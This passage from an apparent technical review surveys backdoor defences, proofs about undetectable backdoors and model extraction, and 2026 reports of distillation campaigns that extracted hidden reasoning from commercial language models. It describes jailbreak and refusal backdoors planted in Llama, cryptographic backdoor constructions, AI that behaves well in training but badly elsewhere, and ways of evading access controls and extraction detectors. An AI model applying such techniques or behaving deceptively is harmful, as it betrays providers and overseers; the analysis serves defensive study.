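Most defences easily removed the BadNets patch. Every defence rated poorly against the 2017 Blended attack on all four datasets, so older attacks can still be hard to defend against. ANP, the pruning method whose repairs Min and colleagues later undid with a little retraining, did well on three datasets but much worse on Tiny ImageNet. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering were so ineffective that Wu and colleagues advise against using them. Abad and colleagues also found that Spectral Signatures tends to preserve accuracy but leave the backdoor active. The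 two groups used different code and different lists of attacks, so their agreement on Spectral Signatures is stronger evidence than either result alone.

More poison made backdoors harder to remove for some defences, but others were unexpectedly less effective at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent than at 10. The results for ABL show why. ABL isolates the examples that a network learns fastest, treats them as poisoned, and trains the network to forget them. Wu and colleagues ran it against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 and checked the 500 examples it had isolated. All 500 were poisoned at the 10 per cent rate, but none were at 5 per cent, so ABL made the network forget 500 clean images. An evaluator who tested only the higher rate, believing it to be the harder case, would have judged the defence successful.

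A defence that works against a sophisticated attack may fail against a crude one. When Abad and colleagues tested Compatibility Clustering on CIFAR-100, the simple BadNets attack still succeeded 93.8 per cent of the time. Old and simple attacks are therefore worth keeping in a benchmark.

### Language models with planted behaviour

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews a US government research programme on backdoors, counts BackdoorLLM among the first backdoor benchmarks for language models. In *BackdoorLLM* (2024), Li, Huang and colleagues implemented eight attacks and tested seven defences against five of them, all of which poison the training data. They planted two kinds of backdoor in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The trigger for a refusal backdoor makes the model turn down harmless requests, while the trigger for a jailbreak backdoor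 makes it comply with harmful ones.

The table gives attack success rates for six of the defences, averaged over the five attacks. CROW and CleanGen were designed for language models. CROW retrains the model so that its internal activations change more smoothly from layer to layer. CleanGen compares each token the model generates with a second model's output and replaces suspicious tokens.

| Defence | Refusal backdoor | Jailbreak backdoor |
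|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Quantisation (storing parameters less precisely) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changed decoding settings | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |

The undefended jailbreak figure in this table comes from Li and colleagues' main attack results. Their table of defences gives 96.14 per cent instead. That average and the five numbers behind it are identical to their results for a different task, sentiment classification, so they are almost certainly a copying error. The error makes five useless defences seem to lower the success rate by 10 points or more. Li and colleagues' remark that some defences made jailbreaks more likely is true only with the correct figures.

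Li and colleagues conclude that all six defences are much weaker against jailbreaks, which is clearly right for five of them but too harsh on CleanGen. The backdoored models already complied with about 34 per cent of the harmful requests without any trigger, so a defence that only removes the trigger's effect can't be expected to go below that. CleanGen brought the rate from 84 to 42 per cent, more than four-fifths of the way to 34, so most of the remaining compliance is not due to the trigger. Zhu and colleagues needed a clean model for the same reason when they tried to reactivate backdoors in image classifiers.

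The contrast between the two columns shows why matched comparisons are useful. The model, the five attacks and the defences are the same, and only the planted behaviour differs. A paper that tested CROW on refusal backdoors alone would have reported a drop from 84 to 5 per cent and could have presented CROW as a general defence.

The effect of model size also varies between attacks. In a test on film reviews, an attack that edits a few parameters succeeded almost every time on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but only 61 to 71 per cent of the time on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, where chance would give about 50 per cent. An attack that plants a false step in worked examples was more successful on the larger of two Llama 2 models. On GSM8K, it produced the attacker's exact answer 9 per cent of the time with the 7-billion-parameter model and 39 per cent with the 70-billion version,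 presumably because the attack needs a model that can follow the reasoning. Li and colleagues tested no defences against these two attacks because they found no public implementations of any.

### Why a shared list of attacks isn't enough

Testing defences under the same conditions makes their measured results comparable, but a robustness claim is about the worst case. The highest success rate M measured in a benchmark may be lower for defence A than for defence B, but the worst case W could still be higher for A if an attack outside the benchmark exploits a weakness in A. SPECTRE did better than three other filters on standard attacks, but Qi and colleagues later built two attacks that it barely detected.

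A fixed list also becomes less informative as designers work with it. The BackdoorBench website offers its results and backdoored models for download, which makes it easy to reproduce a comparison, but also to adjust a new defence until it does well on those models. A team can do this without being dishonest. Suppose it tries ten equally good versions of a defence, and the measured success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the team publishes the best of the ten results, that number will on average overstate the defence's success rate by almost 8 points, purely by chance.

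The choice of defences also biases these comparisons. Wu and colleagues leave out methods that are hard to reproduce, and Abad and colleagues include only those with working public code. Both rules are necessary in practice, but a benchmark that uses them doesn't show how the omitted methods would have performed.

The most important gap is that hardly any of these attacks were adapted to the defence being tested. Jiang used a naive attacker throughout. Abad and colleagues urge every designer to test against an adaptive attacker, but they use the same five attacks on all 15 defences. Liu and colleagues did include rewriting, but with two general-purpose tools and only against provenance signals. They cite but did not run the reweighting attack of Allouah and colleagues, which had restored much of the performance that a student loses to antidistillation sampling. The 3.5 points that the QEDKS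 student lost to antidistillation sampling were therefore measured with an attacker who ignored the defence.

Testing many defences with adaptive attacks is slow, because designing a good attack on one defence can take an expert weeks, and a benchmark with 15 defences would need 15 such attacks. Adaptive attacks also conflict with the usual matched comparison, which uses the same attack on every defence, because they are tailored to each one. An evaluator can resolve this by letting the attacks differ but keeping the attacker's resources equal, with the same access, the same query or poisoning budget and the same amount of time to study each defence.

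## What proofs establish and what they leave out

A proof can cover every attack that the threat model allows, while a benchmark can only test attacks that someone has already designed. A proof could therefore supply the upper bound on the worst case W that experiments can't. Researchers call a defence with such a proof certified. Proofs can also show that an attack exists which no efficient defence can stop. In these proofs, a method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

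### A certificate from voting

The simplest certificates deal with poisoned training data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) consider an attacker who can insert or delete a limited number of training examples. The developer splits the data into K separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote. A hash function turns each labelled example into a number that determines which part it goes to, so inserting a poisoned example doesn't move any of the others to a different part.

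Each inserted or deleted example affects the training of only one classifier, so k of them can change at most k votes. In the worst case every changed vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If the two classes have n₁ and n₂ votes, the prediction can't change as long as

**n₁ − n₂ > 2k**

Suppose 250 classifiers vote on a picture, with 140 votes for "bird", 90 for "lorry" and 20 for other classes. With 24 poisoned examples, the worst possible count is 116 to 114, and "bird" still wins. With 25, the count could be 115 to 115, and the outcome would depend on the rule for ties. The certificate therefore covers 24 insertions but only 12 altered pictures, because altering a picture amounts to deleting one example and inserting another, possibly in a different part of the training data.

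This argument holds whatever the trigger, the type of network or the attacker's ingenuity. Even the adaptive attacks that Qi and colleagues used to get past SPECTRE could not defeat the guarantee if they stayed within its limit. But the limit is low. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against nine inserted images, or 0.018 per cent of the training set, while an attacker using the common poisoning rate of 1 per cent could insert 500. On MNIST, they could certify half of the test images against over 500 insertions, or about 0.8 per cent of the training set.

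A little arithmetic explains why higher rates are so costly. The lead can't exceed K, so a certificate against k insertions needs K > 2k. If the attacker controls a share p of N examples, then k = pN, and the average classifier trains on

**N/K < 1/(2p)**

examples. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent that is fewer than 50 examples, however large the whole data set is. Fifty examples may be enough to learn something useful about handwritten digits, but they are far too few for photographs. The developer pays for the certificate with accuracy.

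*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later obtained a somewhat stronger guarantee by using each example to train several classifiers in a structured way. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a defence with N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is right, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

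Within the limit, the certificate guarantees that the poison didn't change the prediction, but not that the prediction is right. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protects against a backdoor only if the trigger wouldn't have worked on a clean model. Zhu and colleagues' adjusted triggers often fooled clean models too, so with such a trigger the certificate could guarantee a wrong prediction.

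The K classifiers must also share nothing that an attacker could have poisoned. If a developer builds all of them by fine-tuning one downloaded model, as is now normal with language models, a single poisoned example in that model's training data could affect every classifier's vote. The threat model does not cover attacks by a supplier who delivers a finished model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

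The malicious supplier is the subject of the best-known negative result. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. An honest company would return a classifier h. The dishonest one returns a classifier h̃ and keeps a secret key, with which it can slightly change any application so that h̃ reverses its decision. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

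**|P(A flags h̃) − P(A flags h)|**

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n (roughly, the length of the key) grows. In the terms of an evaluation, a detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models would catch about 5 per cent of the backdoored ones, so it would be no better than flagging models at random.

The strength of this result depends on what the test can examine. In the black-box version, the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers. The supplier uses digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The supplier builds a signature checker into the classifier and treats part of each application, such as the last digits of the amounts, as a possible signature on the rest. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier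 behaves normally on them, but when an application does contain one, the checker determines the output.

The proof shows that anyone who found an input on which h̃ and h differ would have forged a signature, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. The construction works for any classifier, and seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones. But Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the checker from someone who reads the model's parameters. Such a person still couldn't produce a trigger, but might well be suspicious of a signature checker in a loan model.

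The white-box version withstands a test that sees everything, including the parameters and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower kind of model. The construction for random Fourier features uses a network with one hidden layer:

**h(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))**

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer runs the same algorithm on the same data but draws the numbers from a rigged source that gives them a hidden pattern. Because of this pattern, adding one secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a period. This reverses the sign of each cosine, and therefore of the whole sum, which flips the decision. Distinguishing the rigged numbers from honest ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

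This backdoor is easy to copy, since anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. More importantly, the proof relies on a first layer that stays random. Developers of modern networks train all layers by gradient descent, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

The proofs do show that fine-tuning does not remove every backdoor. Any network can be rebuilt at a similar size so that it computes the same function but has zero gradients everywhere, which means further training changes nothing. A developer who fine-tuned such a model would notice that no parameter had changed, which should raise suspicion.

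These constructions refute the claim that a test catches every backdoor a supplier could plant, because a single exception is enough to disprove a claim about all attacks. They don't show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a real product. A detector's designer can respond by narrowing the threat model, for example to attackers who can only poison the training data.

### Backdoors planted through labels alone

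For one version of that narrower threat model, a recent proof favours the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose secret reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input contains a trigger. The attacker prepares a sample S of inputs labelled according to V, and training turns S into a backdoored model. To find out what this model has learned about V, one can give it an input and see whether the backdoor fires. Thus

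**h(x) = 1 if the backdoor in Train(S) fires on x, and 0 otherwise**

is itself a classifier for V. A defender who has an equally large labelled sample can run the same training and get an equally good classifier. It follows that any rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list is a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attackers' models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy under the easy rule, and the defenders' models did so with 85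 to 93 per cent accuracy. Under the hard rule, both sides stayed at about chance, 50 per cent. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

The weak point is the assumption that the defender has labelled triggers. Someone who has just downloaded a suspect model usually has none, and Neural Cleanse and similar methods try to find the first one. Kaneko began to address this by using Piccolo, a trigger reconstruction method, to propose likely triggers, then labelling them by whether the backdoor fired. The backdoor in this test required all k secret strings to appear in the text. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, and for three to eight, roughly three times as many. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95 per cent accuracy within 10,000 examples.

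The theorem also requires the training triggers to come from the same distribution as those used later. Qi and colleagues' attacks broke this condition by using a weaker trigger in the training data and a stronger one at test time. The theorem does not apply to attackers who edit parameters or tamper with random numbers, so it is consistent with the undetectable backdoors of 2022.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

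A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game. The game takes place within a given class F of possible functions. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f in F. Chance then picks an input x* from the distribution to be the trigger. The attacker replaces f with another function f* from F that gives a different answer on x* but satisfies

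**P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε**

for random x. Finally, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which. The defender may inspect the function completely.

The random choice of trigger matters because an attacker who knew x* in advance could start with an f that already had an odd exception at x*, then plant a backdoor by moving the exception elsewhere. The defender could only guess whether f had been backdoored, since the clean and backdoored cases would look the same.

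If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 − Θ(dε), or one half if that is larger. Here Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor, and d is the VC dimension of the class F. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way.

To check whether an input is the trigger, the defender labels a sample of random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new predictor on the sample, and runs it on the input being checked. Since f* rarely differs from f, a small sample will probably contain none of the altered answers, and the predictor will give the same answer as f. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority answer differs from the suspect function's answer, the input is probably the trigger.

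The constants in the proof sketch give a bound of about 15dε on the risk of error with many repetitions, where d is the VC dimension. For d = 100 and ε = 1/100,000, the bound is 1.5 per cent. For the same d and ε = 1/1,000, it exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. A large neural network can have a VC dimension in the billions, and the guarantee would then be meaningful only if the attacker kept the backdoor extremely rare.

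The general method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever the class can be learned efficiently, and that defence can sometimes be much easier than learning. Their example is the decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf containing the answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, and the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one. The trees then disagree on every input that follows both paths, which is at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If the attacker may change at most one answer in 2⁴⁰, then a + b must be at least 40, so one of the leaves must be at depth 20 or more. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, less than 0.1 per cent of inputs go that deep. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches depth 20 and will rarely be wrong.

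Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence can detect backdoors in all efficient programs. In the proof, the attacker uses an obfuscator, which rewrites programs so that no efficient method can tell apart two that behave identically. The original function is an obfuscated program that generates random-looking answers, and the backdoored version flips one of those answers. No efficient defender can distinguish the two noticeably better than by guessing.

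A function with random-looking answers would be useless as a product, and Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like their construction. They also point out that the defender would win easily with access to the original key. This suggests that records of how a supplier built a model could help an auditor more than unlimited time to examine the finished model.

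They are more broadly interested in AI systems that might learn to behave well in training and badly elsewhere, and they use backdoors as an analogy for these systems. The analogy is weakest where it assumes a random trigger, because nothing would make such a system pick at random when to behave badly. A defence that depends on the trigger being random may therefore not work on these systems.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

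Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare the way a defender might remove even an undetectable backdoor to handwashing, which removes germs without first detecting them. Suppose a program P for adding numbers modulo n gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P again to add the results, which cancels out u. Each of the three steps is wrong about 15 per cent of the time, so the result is wrong at most 45 per cent of the time. The majority answer over many choices of u is therefore almost certainly right, even though the user never learns which inputs were bad.

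Their definition of security follows the same idea. The defender starts with a suspect model f̃, checks on random samples that its overall error is low, and produces a new model g. The method is secure if g has practically the same distribution for every accurate f̃, whether or not it contains a backdoor. The supplier then has no influence over g beyond what the defender has agreed to tolerate. (Differential privacy rests on a similar argument, about a person's data instead of a supplier's model.)

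One of their methods applies to functions of n bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which record whether the number of ones in some set of positions is odd or even. The method assumes that every non-zero weight in the true function has absolute value at least τ. The defender queries f̃ to find out which parities have large weights, then re-estimates those weights from clean labelled data. The supplier can't alter the list of parities without making f̃ noticeably inaccurate, and the new weights are estimated without using f̃.

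The guarantee holds however clever the supplier is, but it relies on strong assumptions about the task. The inputs must be uniformly distributed, and the true labels must be close to a function with no small weights. The suspect model's mean squared error must also be at most (τ/6)², which for τ = 0.1 is below 0.0003.

A second method, for tasks where the true answer is nearly a linear function of n numbers, repairs one answer at a time. The defender queries f̃ at two random points that lie on a line with the input, and extrapolates. This needs no clean data, but it magnifies errors. To guarantee an answer within δ, f̃ must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so f̃ would have to be about 61,000 times as precise as the repaired answer. Recognising a bird in an image is also far from a linear task.

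Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that methods that only query the model need some such assumption. If the true function has no structure, mitigation takes about as much clean data as training a new model, so the defender could train a new one instead. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models, which seems fair.

### What is provable about extraction

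Theory offers less to a provider who wants to stop copying. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while the owner keeps control of their use, includes a proof that no such scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited queries. To prevent a copy with error below ε, the owner must keep the number of answers N below a cap:

**N < c · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²**

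Here d measures the complexity of the model, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and c is a constant. Preventing a copy with 20 per cent error requires a cap four times as strict as preventing one with 10 per cent error. The theorem shows that such a cap is necessary but not that it is sufficient. If the attacker's student is already a competent language model, it has far less to learn and may need many fewer answers.

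Obfuscation, which helped the attacker in the backdoor game, helps the owner here. *OML* also proves that a suitable obfuscator would let an owner hand over a model that resists extraction, but existing obfuscators are far too slow for a large neural network.

A model can be easy to copy even when a related problem is proven hard. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) deals with auditors who query a model to compare its treatment of different groups, and who might use the answers to copy it. Finding a small set of these queries that identifies the model exactly is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. But an attacker doesn't need a small set or an exact copy, and the cases that occur in practice may be easy.

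Karchmer (2022) defines query-monitoring defences, such as PRADA, as those that analyse the distribution of a client's queries to try to detect extraction. Such a defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversarial clients and stops them from reconstructing the model. A defence with both properties could provide provable security. Some models are easy to copy with carefully chosen queries but hard to learn from ordinary ones, so a detector that forced every client to send ordinary-looking queries would protect these models.

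The main theorem shows that, assuming learning parity with noise is hard, no efficient defence of this kind can be both complete and sound, even for decision trees of moderate size. Learning parity with noise means finding a secret set of positions from random bit strings, each labelled only by whether it has an odd number of ones in those positions, with some labels wrong. The attacker relies on the same hardness to disguise chosen queries as random ones. An efficient detector without the attacker's secret can't distinguish the two, so it catches attackers about as often as it wrongly flags honest clients.

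The provider can still limit the number of queries, verify customers' identities or change the answers, none of which depends on how the queries look. The result doesn't show that thieves use such disguises. People who copy language models may not need them, since the detectors in Liu and colleagues' benchmark largely missed an attacker who sent real chat requests. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda et al. derive a related limit for detectors that look for people searching for adversarial examples. They bound the detection rate in terms of the false-positive rate, which is more useful to a provider who has to choose a threshold.

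Defences that change a model's answers also have provable limits, at least for yes-or-no classifiers. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats such a defence as a procedure that sometimes gives the wrong answer at random, and proves that the attacker then needs only a logarithmic factor more queries. An attacker can remove most of this noise by repeating each query. If each answer is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently, the majority of nine answers is wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. A provider can prevent this by storing each answer and returning it when the query is repeated, but the attacker can still ask about neighbouring inputs.

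*QUEEN* (2024) presents a defence for classifiers that return probabilities, and proves that whatever function an attacker applies to the altered probabilities, the result can't come closer to the originals than a stated distance. This bound covers adaptive attackers, including the kind that D-DAE represents, but only if they aim to restore the original answers. It doesn't limit how capable a student model trained on the altered answers becomes, which is usually what the provider cares about. The students that Javaheri and colleagues trained on defended text almost caught up after reinforcement learning, although nobody had restored the teacher's text. The theorem behind the distillation game does address what a student gains, but it gives each side's best move only within a fixed budget for reweighting answers.

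## What providers and governments report from deployed models

Researchers designed the attackers in the experiments and proofs above. In 2026, several companies and the US government described real attempts to copy commercial language models, and two of the companies published figures for how well their new defences work.

Many of these attackers wanted the models' hidden reasoning, so they had to get the service to reveal it.

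### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Google Cloud reported extraction attacks on Google's models during 2025, some aimed at the models' reasoning. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting answers from OpenAI's models.

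In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought | Some of the grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
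| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing of product plans |

These numbers are far larger than the query budgets in published experiments. Liu and colleagues allowed their attacker 1,000 queries in the defence tests, and Jiang allowed 10,000. A defence that makes no difference at 1,000 queries may well behave differently at 13 million, so the benchmarks are a poor guide to campaigns of this size.

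The average account sent about 700 requests. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy the model with those of unrelated customers. A detector such as PRADA examines one client's queries at a time, so each check would cover only a small part of such a campaign. Anthropic instead looks for similar prompts across many accounts. A single request for careful data analysis with complete reasoning is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

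This method finds repetitive campaigns more easily than varied ones, so the campaigns Anthropic found may not be typical. The count also excludes any campaigns Anthropic missed.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, and that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own services. But outsiders can't inspect the evidence, which consists of IP addresses, payment methods and account records. Anthropic also reports that when it released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This fits an attempt to copy the best available model, but ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly.

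Even correctly identifying who extracted a model's abilities doesn't show how much the student model gained. Anthropic claims that the accused companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models. Testing this claim would require training the same model without Claude's answers, and only the accused companies could do that.

The next campaign took place in July, and OpenAI described it on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators tried to make OpenAI's models reproduce their hidden reasoning, but didn't break any encryption or get into a database. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern.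 OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

The 16,000 requests were attempts, and OpenAI did not say how many succeeded. They averaged at most four per user, which again makes the campaign hard to detect from any single account. When OpenAI investigated further, it found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI*. The first pattern had matched less than a third of the users OpenAI eventually found.

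OpenAI believes that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but it isn't sure that all the operators belonged to one group. In July, before OpenAI made this accusation, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Business Today says the campaign may have helped to train K3, but Moonshot released the model on 16 July, eight days before the campaign's peak, so at most the earlier, low-volume activity could have contributed. Moonshot's denial may therefore be true even if OpenAI is right about who ran the campaign.

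In early July, outside researchers tested the interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and recovered hidden reasoning from all three by exploiting weaknesses in how the services handled encrypted reasoning. They reported the problem to the providers and described it in a paper dated 10 August, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses the researchers had shown it.

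This result comes from people outside the companies, unlike the counts of accounts and requests. It refutes any claim that the three services kept reasoning hidden at the time. After the providers acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. This is useful evidence that the fixes worked against those attacks, but weak evidence that they would work against different ones.

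On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about distillation by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said these companies had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They also said the campaigns had been running since at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew of them.

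The advisory independently supports the companies' accusations only if the agencies had their own evidence. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so some of their evidence may be the same as the company's. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' development strategy. Request counts alone can't establish this, because they don't show what else went into the models.

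In another report, published in September and summarised by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Anthropic through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. Moonshot may have kept the answers for training, but a company can also relay requests to give its customers better answers. A count of such requests is therefore better evidence of unauthorised use than of distillation. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of recovering Claude's hidden reasoning by a method related to the one in the August paper.

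### Anthropic's estimate of harvested data

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gives an early estimate that new defences had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes three kinds of defence. The first restricts how hidden reasoning can move between conversations, models and organisations. For example, older models with weaker safeguards can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones. The second is a pair of classifiers that look for attempts to extract reasoning. Finally, Anthropic links accounts by their wording, payment methods and timing, and bans whole networks, sometimes less than two hours after an operation begins.

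In the version quoted by The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the estimate is that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This does not measure all distillation. A thief who gave up on hidden reasoning and trained on final answers instead would extract no reasoning tokens, but would still be copying the model.

The range is also wide, because a 90 per cent fall leaves ten times as much data as a 99 per cent fall. Falls of this size would reduce the 16 million exchanges from February to between 160,000 and 1.6 million. Even the lower figure is 16 times the number of prompts in Jiang's experiment.

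A larger problem is that Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts of harvested data that a provider detects before and after a change in its defences, and U₁ and U₂ the amounts it misses. Then

**measured fall = 1 − D₂/D₁**

**true fall = 1 − (D₂ + U₂)/(D₁ + U₁)**

Suppose a provider detects 100 units of harvested data before the change and misses another 20. Afterwards, some distillers give up and others learn to avoid detection, so the provider detects 5 units and misses 55. Detected harvesting has fallen by 95 per cent, but total harvesting has fallen by 50 per cent.

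The measured fall can also be too small. If the provider's detectors improve between the two periods, D₂ may include activity that the earlier detectors would have missed. The provider can reduce this error by running its newest detector on stored traffic from both periods, but it would still miss campaigns that this detector can't recognise.

Some evidence suggests that much of the fall is real. Restrictions on moving reasoning between conversations can block an attack even if nobody detects it, and the August researchers found that their attacks had stopped working. But the number measures activity only on Anthropic's platform. As KultureGeek points out, a fall there doesn't prove that the attackers have given up, or that they haven't moved to other providers.

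Anthropic also reports that its classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, which could still mean blocking just under 1,000 of every million honest requests. Calculating this rate requires deciding which blocked requests were honest. That is difficult when proxy networks mix honest and dishonest traffic, and a different rule for deciding could change the result. A false-positive rate also needs to be reported with a detection rate, since a classifier that never blocks anything has no false positives. Anthropic compares the system's robustness to that of its safeguards against bioweapons, but readers can't work out from this comparison what share of extraction attempts gets through.

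The defences also burden honest customers. Some developers had to change their software, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks. The charge makes repeated attempts more expensive for a thief, but a customer whose request was blocked by mistake also pays.

Anthropic has given up a lot of revenue. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. The three agencies had estimated that the six Chinese companies together obtained billions of tokens from several providers. The two figures measure different things. Anthropic's may include ordinary requests that pass through proxy networks, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much distillation was prevented.

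Anthropic said Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had tried to distil Claude's abilities while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times. A US government centre had judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weights model for cyber tasks, but that assessment is not evidence of where the model's abilities came from.

### OpenAI's test with automated attackers

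OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports results from the company's own attacks on two models rather than counts of attacks by outsiders. The models were GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The attackers tried to recover reasoning that the model had produced for either an earlier request or the current one. The table gives their average success rates.

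| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI used six AI models as attackers, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Each attacker adapted to the target's replies and had only the information available to an outside user.

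This test avoids the main problem with Anthropic's estimate. OpenAI launched every attack itself, so it can count them without having to detect them. The high success rates against GPT-6 Astra also show that the attackers could beat a real product's safeguards.

However, an attacker can choose which reasoning to target. Attacks on the old model worked best against reasoning from an earlier request, with a success rate of 54.0 per cent, while attacks on the new model work best against reasoning from the current request, with a success rate of 0.9 per cent. For an attacker who can target either, the success rate therefore fell by a factor of 60, not the 270 calculated from the first row alone.

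The figures are also averages, while a robustness claim concerns the most successful attacker. If the six models contributed equally, one of them could have succeeded about 5.4 per cent of the time on the current request while the other five always failed. The highest of the six rates would be more useful for judging the defence. An attacker can also retry after a failure, so a low success rate per attempt does not by itself mean that little reasoning will leak.

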